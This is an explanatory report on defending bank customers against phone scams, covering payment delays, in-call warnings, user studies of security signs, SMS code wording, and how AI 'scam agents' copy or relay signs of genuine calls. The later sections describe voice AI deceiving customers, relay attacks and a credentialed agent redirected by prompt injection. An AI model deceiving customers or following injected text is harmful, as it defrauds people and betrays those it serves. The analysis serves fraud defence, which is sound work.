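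### Delaying the payment

When a customer believes the caller and is about to send the money, the bank can still delay the payment. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper proposes such a delay and describes existing ones in Singapore and the UK.

| Country | What triggers the delay | Length | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (proposed) | A transfer of 10,000 rupees or more to a person or small firm | 1 hour | The customer can cancel |
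| Singapore | A new device, reset login details or a first transfer to a new payee | At least 12 hours | The bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments |
| UK | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to 72 hours | The bank explains the hold and may contact the receiving bank or the police |

The Indian threshold, a little over $100, looks well chosen. Transfers above it make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so small everyday payments can remain instant. The delay would not help most victims, but their losses are small. Because the threshold applies to each transaction, a caller could avoid the delay by asking for twenty payments of 9,900 rupees. To prevent this, banks would have to add up payments to the same recipient, and preferably those to several new recipients within a short time.

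The Reserve Bank expects the one-hour delay to break the caller's psychological hold over the victim, which seems most likely if the call ends. But a scam agent costs little to run and can stay on the line for the full hour, telling the customer to expect a routine request for confirmation from the bank. The proposal also lets customers exempt a particular payment or payee from the delay, and the Reserve Bank admits that fraudsters may talk victims into doing so. One answer would be to delay each exemption too, so that, for example, a payee added today becomes exempt tomorrow.

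Singapore's delay also applies to criminals who have got into an account. If a caller tricks a customer into restoring access on a new phone, the caller may have to wait half a day before moving much money, and the bank can use that time to alert the customer through the old phone.

Under the UK's approach, the bank picks out suspicious payments. This spares most honest customers but depends on how well the bank can tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the bank's system flags half of fraudulent transfers and 1% of honest ones. It would hold about 200 honest payments for every fraud it caught. These rates are invented, but the imbalance will persist as long as fraud is rare. A wrongly held payment can matter a great deal if it is the deposit on a house.

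Banks can improve those odds by combining signals. The Philippine rules require monitoring for unusually rapid transfers, new recipients and unrecognised devices. A bank whose app can detect that the customer is on a phone call could add that signal.

The Indian paper also proposes that a second person approve transfers above 50,000 rupees by people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities. These customers would choose the person themselves, and could change their choice or opt out after 24 hours. Transfers above that amount account for nearly 92% of the money lost to reported fraud. Somebody outside the call is much less likely to share the victim's panic. But the rule would give the second person a veto over another adult's money, and age may be a poor guide to who needs protection, since the "safe account" story appealed far more to younger people in the Barclays poll. Moneylife's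 *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026), an Indian explainer, raises the same concern about autonomy for the whole package.

Another proposal works even if the victim ignores every warning. Banks would cap what an account could receive at about 2.5 million rupees a year until they had checked that its holder had a genuine need for more. This would make it harder for criminals to collect large sums in accounts borrowed or bought from other people.

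A bank can also use a warning shown before a payment as evidence that the customer knew the risk. When the UK's payments regulator told large banks to check that a payee's name matched the account, a post on Bentham's Gaze welcomed the change but said that banks must not use it to shift the remaining losses onto victims.

### Warnings and blanked screens during a call

Phones can detect that a customer is on a call with a stranger while using a banking app, which banks often can't. Google began testing a warning for this situation in the UK with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut (Google, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*, 2025). The warning appears when a customer opens a participating app while sharing the phone's screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts. One tap ends both the call and the screen sharing. A customer who wants to continue has to wait 30 seconds.

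Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* reports that the company has since extended the warning to most major UK banks, started pilots in Brazil and India, and begun one in the United States with JPMorganChase and Cash App. Google says the UK pilot helped "thousands" of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. That figure doesn't show how many of the calls were scams, how many customers waited out the 30 seconds and carried on, or how much money the warning saved. Google could estimate the savings by comparing fraud losses among customers who received the warning with losses among similar customers who didn't.

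The warning puts little burden on customers by Herley's test because it interrupts so few of them. An honest customer will see it only occasionally, perhaps when sharing a screen with a support technician and then checking a balance. The warning also works in the callback scam, where the customer calls the criminal, because it depends on whether the number is in the customer's contacts, not on who placed the call.

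Blanking the screen requires even less of the customer. While a customer is sharing their screen, Android hides login fields and payment screens from the criminal watching. Pogorelec reports that in October 2026 Google began extending this protection from apps to websites opened in Chrome, on phones with Android 15 or later. Google also says Android protects one-time passcodes during calls with unknown numbers.

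Another new protection deals with call forwarding. A scammer who persuades a customer to type a short code into the phone's dial pad can receive the customer's incoming calls, including any code or fraud alert the bank delivers by voice. Pogorelec reports that Android will warn people before a forwarding code takes effect, starting in December 2026 on Pixel and some other phones, and will stop apps from turning on forwarding in the background.

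These protections don't help if the caller dictates an account number and the customer types it in without sharing the screen. The warning also doesn't appear if the caller's number is in the customer's contacts, so a careful customer who has saved the bank's number would get no warning when a scammer spoofed it. If the customer's bank takes part in verified financial calls, Android should already have ended that call, which gives banks good reason to join both schemes.

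## Do customers apply what they have learned during a live call?

Never-ask rules and app confirmations, unlike blocked calls and payment delays, work only if customers remember the rule or notice that a confirmation is missing while a caller is giving them reasons to continue. Several research teams have run fake scams to find out how often people do so.

### When a familiar sign goes missing

The experiment most similar to a missing app confirmation involved bank websites. In the 2000s, Bank of America and several other firms asked customers to choose a picture, which the website displayed above the password box at every login. Customers were not supposed to enter their password if the picture was missing. A fake website wouldn't normally have the picture, just as a scam agent can't send a prompt through CommBank's app.

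In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues gave 67 customers of one bank five small online tasks, such as looking up a balance. Twenty-eight customers logged in to their own accounts. The other 39 played the role of a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor cared about password security.

Software on the laptop altered the login page during the last three tasks. It first removed the "https" in the address and the padlock, which are signs of an encrypted connection. In the next task it replaced the picture with a notice saying the bank was upgrading its "award winning" picture feature. In the last task it replaced the whole page with a browser warning that recommended closing the site.

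| Change to the login page | Entered a password anyway, all participants | Entered a password anyway, own accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| No "https" or padlock | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture replaced by an upgrade notice | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

Nearly everyone accepted the upgrade notice, even though it misspelled "maintenance". Only two of the 25 people risking their own accounts stopped. With so few participants, the true share of customers who would stop could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, but even 26% is low.

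Most participants were university students using a university laptop, so some may have felt safer than they would at home. But the researchers also turned away 11 customers who didn't know about the picture or had never used it, and those customers would hardly have noticed if it was missing. A later experiment, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, found that practice with the pictures, higher pay and security reminders all made no difference to how well the pictures worked.

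A scam agent could easily reuse the bank's excuse and say that CallerCheck is down for an upgrade. Customers might do somewhat better on the phone than on the web, because CommBank tells them to ask for the prompt, and those who ask are at least waiting for it. They might also do worse, because a caller, unlike a notice on a web page, can answer their doubts.

The full-page warning did much better, stopping 14 of the 22 people who used their own accounts. It showed them something alarming and blocked access to the password box. Monzo's Call Status can show a similar warning, telling customers to hang up, but only if they think to open it.

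A familiar sign can also weaken a good warning. One participant clicked past the browser warning, then typed his password because he saw his picture. The banks had encouraged this by telling customers that the picture meant it was safe to log in. A bank that confirms its calls in an app should therefore say only that it is on the line, not that it is safe to do what the caller asks.

### Rules tested on simulated scam calls

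In March 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues used an automatic dialler to ring 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, without telling the staff beforehand that it was an experiment (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). A recorded voice announced a problem and asked the listener to press 1, then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, which US criminals use for identity theft. The system recorded that someone had pressed a digit, but not which one. It then told people that the call was an experiment and asked why they had or hadn't believed it.

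The researchers divided the phones into ten groups of 300 and varied the story, the voice and the displayed number. They counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and didn't say afterwards that they were unconvinced.

The caller's story mattered most. In two groups, the voice claimed to be from the US tax office, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), calling from Washington about a lawsuit or an unclaimed refund. It possibly tricked 3 of 600 people. When it claimed to be from a university payroll office, with a problem or a bonus to report, it possibly tricked 39 of 600. The payroll calls also displayed a local area code, which could explain part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, between two groups that got the same kind of voice and the same local area code, the tax story possibly tricked 6 of 300 people and the payroll story 21 of 300.

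Of the 14 people who recorded a reason for disbelieving a tax call, ten said the IRS wouldn't make a call like that. The IRS had published many warnings about such scams, and the news media had covered them. People seem to have learned a never-ask rule and used it on a live call, which is encouraging for such rules. But a rule about the tax office did little to protect people when the caller claimed to be their employer. Staff may also have fallen for the payroll story more often because it concerned their next pay packet, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the IRS's warnings.

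The study's abstract names spoofed caller ID as a key factor, but its test doesn't support this. When the caller ID showed the name "W-2 Administration" (a W-2 is a US tax form), 31 of 300 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 of 300 without the name, a difference that could well be due to chance.

Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the percentages understate how often the stories worked on people who heard them. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 during these unexpected calls, 148 (58%) went on to enter digits when prompted by the recorded voice, though a few later explained that their digits were false.

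#### People who knew a scam call was coming

In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson recruited 186 students at the University of California, Irvine, who agreed to receive a scam call at some point in the next three months. Human callers phoned from a campus number, posed as staff from the registrar, the parking service or the IT office, and asked for one piece of personal information.

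Despite the warning, 58 students (31%) gave the caller the information requested. The rate depended heavily on what the caller asked for. Of the 44 students asked for an email address, 33 gave it, as did 17 of the 33 asked for a postal address. Of the 58 students asked for a Social Security number, only one gave it. Anyone can look up a student's email address in the campus directory, so giving it out matters little, and the 31% figure overstates the danger.

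Americans hear from childhood that their Social Security number is a secret. They are much less used to treating a one-time passcode as one, since each code is new, expires in minutes, and is meant to be given to someone. Customers who have read codes to real call-centre staff have even less reason to keep them secret. Banks probably can't count on customers to be as reluctant to share passcodes as these students were to share their Social Security numbers.

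Being suspicious didn't always protect people. One student asked why the caller needed his computer's IP address (its number on the internet), but later gave it. Customers need to know what to do when they have doubts, so "hang up" is a more useful lesson than "be careful".

Harris and colleagues had no group of students who hadn't been warned, so they couldn't measure how much the warning helped.

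### How long a warning lasts

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Some had received a leaflet about phone scams and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Four students then phoned the researchers, claimed that their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. The callers also said that there was nothing to be ashamed of and that three other people had needed the same help that morning.

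In the unwarned group, 12 of 26 people (46%) did as the caller asked. Only one of the 11 people who had received the leaflet a week earlier did so (9%), but six of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier did (55%), so the leaflet seemed to have stopped working.

These groups are very small, so an exact test suits them better than the approximation the researchers used. It gives p-values of about 0.06 for both the drop after one week and the rise after two, meaning that if the leaflet did nothing, chance would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time. The true compliance rate after one week could plausibly be as high as 41%.

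The researchers also counted people who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, so the benefit across everyone who received it was probably smaller than the drop from 46% to 9% suggests. A bank's results would include the many customers who ignore what it sends them. The two-week result is more worrying given that all 11 people in that group remembered the leaflet and more than half still ran the program.

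One reason may be that "verify all requests" is vague and doesn't mention downloads, websites or calls from the IT department. The effect of a specific rule, such as "we will never phone you and ask you to install anything", might last longer, but this experiment didn't test such a rule.

Harris and colleagues found no sign of fading in the period they tested. Of the students called one to two months after the warning, 30% gave the information, compared with 32% of those called two to three months after. This fits the Dutch result if most of the fading happens in the first few weeks, and the researchers note that they may have started too late to see it.

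*Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis from the University of Twente, pooled experiments from 2015 to 2021 and found a medium average benefit of about half a standard deviation. A benefit of that size would cut compliance in the Dutch experiment from 46% to roughly 26%. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article for security practitioners, reports that one round of training isn't enough and that repeating the same message doesn't work either.

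A bank that sends its customers a yearly leaflet would therefore leave most of them unprotected for most of the year. A legitimate voice AI agent that states the rule at the start of each call does a little better, but many customers hear from their bank only a few times a year, and they would soon stop noticing the wording.

A large bank could measure this far more precisely. To detect a fall in compliance from 10% to 7%, it would need about 1,400 customers in each group who listened to the whole call, compared with 11 in the Dutch study. The bank should ask for consent first, as Harris and colleagues did. Tu and colleagues called people unannounced, and complaints led the university's ethics board to pause the calls for about 12 hours.

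### Warnings that arrive with the code

A bank can put the rule in the text message that carries the passcode, so customers don't have to remember it. They have to look at that message to find the code. The wording and order of the message matter a great deal.

In *Mind your SMSes* (2017), Siadati, Nguyen and colleagues sent volunteers a Google verification code they hadn't requested, then a fake message asking them to send it back. According to an article one of the researchers published in Information Security Buzz, more than 300 people took part without knowing the experiment involved text-message fraud.

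Bardsley's *Keep verification fraud at bay* describes a comparison of 16 fake messages. The most effective one asked whether the person had requested a password reset and told them to reply with "Cancel" and the code if they had not. Half of recipients sent the code. Phone scammers use the same trick when they ask for a code to "cancel" a payment, which makes handing it over seem cautious.

The team then added warnings to the message with the code and repeated the most effective attack. When "Please ignore this message if you did not request a code" came before the code, only 8% of people sent the code. Warnings after the code were less effective, and the researchers concluded that people stop reading once they have found the number.

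A Japanese experiment had similar results. In *Vulnerability Exploiting SMS Push Notifications*, Shibayama and Kikuchi paid 81 online workers to open accounts on three dummy websites. When the workers registered on the third site, they received a text with a code that would reset their password on the first. The code was entered by 14 of 19 people when the text had no warning, and by 15 of 19 when the warning was in the middle. None of seven people entered it when the text began with a warning in Japanese.

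Sending errors had reduced that group to seven people, which is too few for much confidence, since even a true failure rate of 40% would occasionally produce such a result. An English warning at the beginning worked much less well on these Japanese readers. Of the 16 who received it, 10 entered the code, so banks should send warnings in the customer's own language. Phone notifications often show only the first lines of a text, which is another reason to put the warning first.

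#### A Barclays customer who read the warning

Neither experiment included a caller who could argue with the warning. In *Scam watch*, a column from the British consumer group Which?, Lipson answers a letter from Ian, a Barclays customer who faced such a caller.

Ian first received a genuine call from Barclays' fraud team. He wasn't sure it was real, so he hung up and rang the number on his card, as banks advise. Someone had spent £120 at a supermarket with it. Barclays refunded Ian and cancelled the card. Two days after the new card arrived, another caller claimed to be from Barclays and asked about a £589 payment to Deliveroo, a food delivery company. Ian didn't recognise it. The caller offered to cancel it and some other fraudulent payments, but said he needed the one-time passcodes Barclays had texted to Ian.

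Ian objected that the texts said not to share the codes with anyone. The caller replied that Ian knew this was Barclays, because Barclays had contacted him before. Ian read out the codes. He hung up only when another code arrived, for a payment of more than £900.

The caller didn't dispute the rule. He argued that he was really from Barclays, citing the earlier genuine call as evidence. A never-ask rule is supposed to make his identity irrelevant, since the real bank wouldn't ask for the code either. But "don't share this with anyone" doesn't say that the bank won't ask, and many people would assume that "anyone" excludes the bank that sent the code. Barclays made that exception in the rule it published in 2020. Adding "not even Barclays" to the text would have given the caller a harder objection to answer.

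Ian had carefully confirmed that one call was genuine, so he trusted the next one. Lipson thinks the fraudsters were probably counting on this. She suggests they already had his phone number and old card details, and may have obtained the new card number through a system that updates the card details held by businesses that bill customers automatically.

Customers are therefore especially at risk just after a real fraud alert. A legitimate agent could end the alert call by saying, "We won't ring you again about this. If anyone does, hang up." The bank could repeat the promise in its app. Unlike a general rule, this advice concerns an event customers have just experienced, and they need to remember it for only a week or two.

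The message about the £900 payment apparently worked where the general warning had not. Ian doesn't explain why, but a new payment may have seemed odd when the caller was supposed to be cancelling payments. A passcode text could use this by giving the facts before the code: "Someone is paying £900 with your card. If a caller wants this code, hang up, even if they say they're from Barclays. Code: 123456." This example is invented, but it follows the order that worked in the experiments.

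Siadati and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the customer reading anything, according to *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraud by text. It would use location data from phone companies to detect requests for codes that come from attackers. The bank could then withhold the code, so the customer couldn't read it out.

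### Warnings during the call

A phone can also display or speak a warning while the scammer is talking, and warnings that interrupt more forcefully seem to work better. Tu and colleagues cite a browser experiment by Egelman and colleagues in which 79% of participants heeded warnings that interrupted them, compared with 13% for warnings that didn't. Google's in-call warning, with its 30-second wait, also interrupts the user.

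Visual warnings don't help people who can't see them, and a person holding a phone to their ear may miss them too. Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings on 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans. The participants had signed up for an interview about unwanted online communication, and the day before it, the researchers called them with a recorded scam about either interest rates or Social Security. A third heard only the scam, a third first heard a short warning, and a third first heard a longer warning that also explained what real banks or government agencies never do.

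Only two people pressed 1 as the scam demanded. Both were blind, and both had heard the longer warning. One pressed it by accident because of trouble with the phone's screen reader. The other wanted to waste the scammer's time to keep them from calling someone more vulnerable.

The paper's title overstates the findings. Of the 72 calls, 41 went to voicemail, and several people declined the call. Among those who answered, 17 of the 19 who heard a warning hung up, as did all seven who heard none. The scams were too unconvincing to fool anyone, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warnings would protect someone who believed the caller.

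The interviews are more informative. In a pilot, participants rejected a version of the warning that asked them to press a key to continue or end the call, because it might sound like part of the scam. Some people thought the male warning voice sounded too much like the voices scammers use. Of the 72 participants, 30 said they associate recorded or artificial voices with scams. Six said they would hang up immediately on hearing one.

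That habit would lead them to hang up on a legitimate voice AI agent, while a scam agent that sounded human would escape suspicion.

#### A language model that listens in

A phone must detect a scam before it can warn about it. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had language models read transcripts of Chinese phone calls and label each conversation as fraud or safe after every turn. Some transcripts came from real calls posted on video sites. Others were artificial, and the harmless artificial ones deliberately included suspicious words.

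Across five models, the system caught 98 to 100% of the scams. When it flagged a real call as fraud, it was almost always right, but most of the models raised many false alarms on the artificial calls. One model flagged a customer-service call about rebooking a flight as soon as the agent mentioned payment.

GPT-4, for example, caught every artificial scam, but only 77% of its fraud verdicts were correct. About half of the artificial conversations were scams, so it must have wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. A detector with those error rates would flag all 50 scams and about 285 genuine calls in the earlier example of 1,000 calls in a bank's name. Only 15% of its warnings would be right, and customers would soon learn to dismiss them.

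This is a pessimistic estimate for ordinary conversations, but the false alarms came mostly from calls involving identity checks, financial details or urgent decisions, which are common in banking. Even an agent telling customers what it will never ask for has to mention codes, passwords and moving money, and those words might trigger a crude detector. A bank should run its agent's conversations through the common detectors before launch and change any wording that sets them off.

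Letting the models answer "uncertain" helped. The precision of ERNIE, a Chinese model, rose from 70% to 85% on the artificial calls, while the share of scams it caught fell from 100% to 94%. The tested models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

No phone users took part, so the experiment measures detection and doesn't show whether a person who trusts the caller would obey the warning. Schechter and colleagues' study of a full-page warning is better evidence on that question, and about a third of the people using their own accounts went past the warning.

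### Memory, attention or neither

Signs that customers have to remember are the least reliable, but some rules last better than others. The tax-office rule is the best example, perhaps because people who remember that "they would never call about this" can reject a call from its first sentence. A rule about codes helps only at the end of the call, after the caller has had several minutes to build trust. For this reason, a promise never to phone about suspicious payments seems better than a promise never to ask for codes on such calls, although a bank could make both.

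A sign that customers have to notice works much better if it appears during a scam call than if it is missing from one. A bank can sometimes show a warning in place of a missing sign. If the customer opens the bank's app during a phone call, and the bank's register shows that it isn't calling them, the app could fill the screen with "You are on a call, and it isn't with us." Someone about to pay into a "safe account" has to open the app to do it, so they would see the message at the right moment without having to look for it. The app would need permission to detect calls, and a customer who was chatting with a friend would have to dismiss the message.

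Protection that requires nothing from the customer avoids these weaknesses, so none of these experiments is directly relevant to it. It is limited by which scams it covers.

Combining several signs helps less than it would if customers missed each one independently. Suppose half of customers ignored a never-ask rule and 36% went past a full-screen warning. If the two failures were independent, 18% of customers would be unprotected. The true figure would be higher, up to 36%, because a customer who already believes the caller is likely to explain away both. A bank would gain more by adding a protection that doesn't depend on what the customer believes, such as a passkey or a payment delay, than by adding another sign.

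## Can a scam agent copy or relay the signs of a real call?

The signs of a genuine call don't protect customers if scammers can produce them too. A scam agent can copy a sign, for example by imitating the voice of the bank's agent, or relay one by getting the real firm to produce it and presenting it to the customer as proof. Some signs that are almost impossible to copy are fairly easy to relay, because a bank's systems will send a real text message or app notification no matter who triggers it.

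The table below applies both tests to nine signs. An audio watermark is an inaudible pattern that speech software adds to the sound it generates so that a detector can recognise it. A passphrase is a secret phrase that the customer and the bank agree on, and that the bank's agent says when it calls.

| Sign | Can a scam agent copy it? | Can it relay it from the real firm? | What would stop this |
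|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Yes, from a recording | No need | Nothing on the call itself |
| Script, including the never-ask rule | Yes | No need | Nothing, but breaking the rule exposes the caller |
| Announcement that the caller is an AI | Yes | No need | Nothing |
| Audio watermark | Not if only the firm can sign it | Yes, by playing the firm's audio | Signing the customer's number, the time and who placed the call |
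| Personal details | Yes, from stolen data | Yes, by ringing the bank as the customer | Disclosing nothing until the bank has identified the caller |
| Passphrase | Only if it leaks | Yes, if the bank says it to an impostor | A new phrase for each call |
| Displayed number | Yes, through spoofing | No need | Signed calls, blocking and checks by the phone |
| App status screen | Not in the real app | Possibly, by ringing the bank as the customer | Showing who started the call |
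| App approval | Not in the real app | Yes, by triggering a real request | Stating the exact action |

Police and ombudsmen have documented criminals obtaining personal details and app approvals this way. The relay entries for watermarks, passphrases and status screens are inferred from how those signs work.

### Why good behaviour can't identify an agent

An honest agent can be polite, warn customers about fraud, invite them to hang up and list the things it will never ask for. A scam agent can say the same words just as easily. For example, the robocall that imitated Barclays promised not to ask for confidential information.

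In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 calls in a bank's name were scams. Suppose all 950 genuine calls open with the never-ask rule, but only five of the scam calls do. A customer who hears the rule then has about a 0.5% chance of being on a scam call, so the opening looks like good evidence that the call is genuine. Once every scam agent copies the opening, that chance rises to 5%, the same as if no caller used it. Customers who learned to trust the opening when few scammers used it will then underestimate their risk by a factor of ten.

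In *AI Identity*, a review of standards for identifying AI agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reach a related conclusion for a different reason. They argue that behaviour can't serve as an identity signal because the same agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt, so an honest agent has no fixed pattern of behaviour to check against. Their review mainly covers agents that deal with other software, such as one that looks up records in another company's system. On the phone, criminals can also imitate whatever pattern customers come to expect.

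Standards bodies have responded with credentials that cryptographically link an agent to the organisation that runs it. Credentials are limited too, because they show who is on the line but not what that party will do next. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent with valid credentials whose goals change because someone has fed it malicious text, an attack known as prompt injection. So a bank that can prove its calls are genuine still needs a never-ask rule. Without one, a customer who has correctly verified the call has no defence if the real agent malfunctions.

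A scam agent can promise never to ask for a code, but it has to break that promise to get one. Economists likewise argue that a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones lose more by sending it.

A customer can't tell that a caller has kept the promise until the call is over, because a scam call can match a genuine one word for word until the forbidden request. That request can expose an impostor, but its absence so far doesn't prove that the caller is genuine.

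The promise also hinders a scammer only on the call where the theft happens. A scam agent can make a first call that breaks no rules, in which it reports an invented payment, thanks the customer and hangs up. The theft comes on a second call, when the customer already trusts the "fraud team". Ian, the Barclays customer, believed a scammer partly because an earlier call had been genuine. Voice AI will probably make this tactic more common, because the first call takes a human scammer several minutes of work but takes almost no effort with a scam agent.

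Scammers can also look for thefts that the list doesn't cover. An August 2026 warning in CommBank's *Latest scams and security alerts* describes callers who tell customers that their card has been compromised and ask them to leave the card, the PIN or cash in the letterbox for collection. A rule about codes, payments, approvals and installations doesn't cover this request, but adding "or hand anything over" would.

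Some instructions help a scammer without being thefts themselves. In October 2025, a caller who claimed to be from HSBC's fraud team told a customer that he would lock her mobile app and that she shouldn't log in while he investigated, according to the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman. This kept her out of the app, where she was most likely to see what was happening to her money. A bank could promise never to tell customers to stay out of their accounts, since it can block access itself if it needs to.

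### Announcements and watermarks

A caller who says "I am an AI assistant" tells the customer what kind of voice they are hearing, but not whom it works for. Honest firms will follow laws that require this announcement, but a criminal can make it, leave it out or put a person on the line. The announcement could help a scam agent if customers know their bank uses an AI assistant.

Ordinary watermarks have a similar weakness. They let a detector identify synthetic speech, but legitimate and scam agents both use it. Criminals can choose software that adds no watermark, so a phone that warned customers about every watermarked voice would mostly flag honest firms.

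A bank could instead use its own watermark, with a digital signature that only the bank can produce. A scam agent couldn't forge the signature, but it could open the call with a recording of the bank's real agent, watermark included. To prevent this, the bank would have to sign the customer's number, the time and who placed the call, and the customer's phone would have to check all three. Such a watermark might survive the old telephone links that strip STIR/SHAKEN signatures, because it would travel in the sound. But phone networks compress speech, which can damage a faint watermark, so engineers would have to test it on real lines.

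C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), the best-known standard for labelling AI output, doesn't suit phone calls. It embeds a signed record in a file to show which AI model made or changed the file. OpenAI, for example, adds these records to images from its DALL·E 3 generator. An ordinary phone call transmits sound without a file, so it can't carry the record.

Incomplete labels could also do harm. Ashraf cites research by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that people distrust authentic content more when its label is incomplete or marked as false than when it has no label. If this is true of calls too, a watermark that often failed to arrive intact would make customers suspicious of the bank's real agent. Ashraf also predicts that criminals will increasingly forge or corrupt such labels as more firms adopt them, but nobody has yet tested this.

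### Numbers, personal details and passphrases

In February 2024, a Monzo customer known as Miss H received a call that combined several copied signs of a real call. *DRN-5214775*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, describes what happened. The caller mentioned a text message she had received two months earlier and said that clicking its link had given a scammer access to her details. The caller also invited her to check the call by searching for the number on her screen. She did, and it matched one of Monzo's.

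The search seemed sensible, but it could only show Miss H who owned the number, not who was using it. Monzo denied that the caller had spoofed its number and said she clearly hadn't checked. The ombudsman found that the number was connected to Monzo's insurance portal, not its scam department, and didn't expect a frightened customer to notice the difference.

Miss H then got a call that seemed to come from her other bank. The second caller told her to move all her money to Monzo, and she did. Both callers were part of the same scam, but two banks that agree are more convincing than one. A single scam agent could play both parts with two voices.

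The caller also knew personal details that Miss H expected only her bank to know. CommBank's *Stay aware of the latest scams and alerts* says that scammers usually get such details through phishing or data breaches. Which?'s *Delivery text scammers could then pose as your bank* describes people who typed their details into a fake parcel-delivery website and later heard from scammers posing as their bank. One caller told a man that the parcel scam had put his savings at risk, and he lost more than £33,000. This story is hard to reject because a real bank's advice after a phishing attack would sound much the same.

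A bank's agent shouldn't offer personal details as proof of its identity, because reciting a customer's address or last payment teaches the customer to trust anyone who has bought the same information.

A passphrase seems better because the customer can keep it out of the data that firms routinely share. Families can also use one against callers who clone a relative's voice. In CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), 74% of Australians surveyed agreed that they should set up a safe word with loved ones, but only 20% had done so. A bank should expect many customers to put off choosing a phrase and others to forget theirs.

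Banks would also have trouble keeping the phrase secret. In a family, only a few people know the word, and they can recognise one another in other ways. A bank's agent has to say the phrase before it knows who has answered the phone, and anyone who hears it once can use it on every later call. If the customer has to say it first instead, a scam agent can ask for it.

The bank could avoid reuse by showing a new phrase in its app for each call, but the phrase would then be a kind of app confirmation. Criminals could relay it if the bank also used it on inbound calls. A criminal could ring the bank posing as the customer, hear the agent say the phrase, and repeat it to the real customer, who would see that it matched the one in the app.

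### How a relay attack works

In comments published by Broker Daily, Australian police describe relays in which one scammer rings the bank and pretends to be the customer while another rings the customer and pretends to be the bank. The customer's answers help the first scammer pass the bank's security checks, and what the bank reveals gives the second scammer details that make the call seem genuine to the customer.

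During a relay, the customer and the bank may both follow their procedures correctly. The customer answers ordinary security questions and the bank hears the right answers, but each is talking to a criminal and neither can tell by listening.

Relays run by people take a lot of work and leave signs. CommBank tells customers to be wary if they hear someone coaching the caller or repeating what the caller says, or if there are long pauses. Any of these could come from two scammers passing answers to each other.

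Voice AI removes some of these signs and much of the work. One program can hold both conversations, so the customer hears no whispering. It can also wait in the bank's queue for an hour without taking up a scammer's time. A criminal breaks even when the share of attempts that succeed equals the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a theft. If voice AI halves the cost of an attempt, in line with the Indian industry estimates of savings on collection agents, it also halves the success rate the criminal needs to break even.

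Some delay will remain, because the bank's question has to reach the customer and the answer has to travel back. But customers may not find this suspicious, since genuine voice agents also pause before they reply. Banks have an extra reason to make their own agents respond quickly, because customers used to prompt replies are more likely to notice a slow one.

Banks that answer inbound calls with voice AI also shorten the wait for criminals. They shouldn't bring back the wait to slow down relays, because quick answers help customers who hang up and ring back. A bank can keep criminals from learning anything useful by withholding the customer's balance, recent payments and address until the caller has confirmed their identity through the app. A customer who signs in and rings from inside the app is even harder to impersonate, because the criminal's call won't come from the customer's app.

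#### Real confirmations used as props

Some scammers don't need a second conversation. In May 2026, CommBank warned that scammers were booking branch appointments for customers through its real website. The customer then received what looked like a CommBank confirmation text, which made the caller seem trustworthy. The scammers later asked for card details or told the customer to approve an app notification to "stop" a transaction.

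In another complaint, about a call in March 2025, the scammer used the victim's own banking app as evidence. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6034453* concerns a company with an account at Zempler, a UK bank. The caller said to the company's director that someone was attempting a large payment, then told him to log in to the real app and confirm that he could see the payment.

The text and the app screen showed only that something had happened at the bank. The scammer could have caused it, so neither proved anything about the caller. Banks can make such signs less useful to scammers by removing or limiting what strangers can trigger. For example, CommBank could ask people to sign in before booking an appointment in an existing customer's name. The text could also say, "Someone booked this online. If a caller told you to expect this message, hang up."

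### A confirmation that states its purpose

A relay works because the customer misunderstands what a genuine confirmation is for. The remedy is for the confirmation to state who started the call, why, and exactly what the customer is approving. The wording in the last column is invented.

| What has happened | Vague message | Message that contradicts the scammer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has rung the customer | "Please confirm this call" | "We rang you at 14:02 about a £240 card payment. You don't need to approve anything." |
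| Someone has rung the bank as the customer | "Please verify your call" | "Someone rang us at 14:02 and said they were you. Did you dial our number yourself?" |
| A payment needs approval | "Approve this request" | "Send £4,900 to Example Transfers. This takes money out of your account. It can't stop or cancel a payment." |
| Someone is adding a new phone | "Your code is 123456" | "This code lets another phone use your account. If a caller wants it, hang up. Code: 123456" |

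CommBank's CallerCheck already distinguishes the first two situations. Customers who have received a call from the bank choose "Yes, I want to continue", while those who have called the bank choose "Yes, I did". During a relay, the customer has received a call but the bank believes they made one, so the prompt asks about a call they never made and the right answer is "No".

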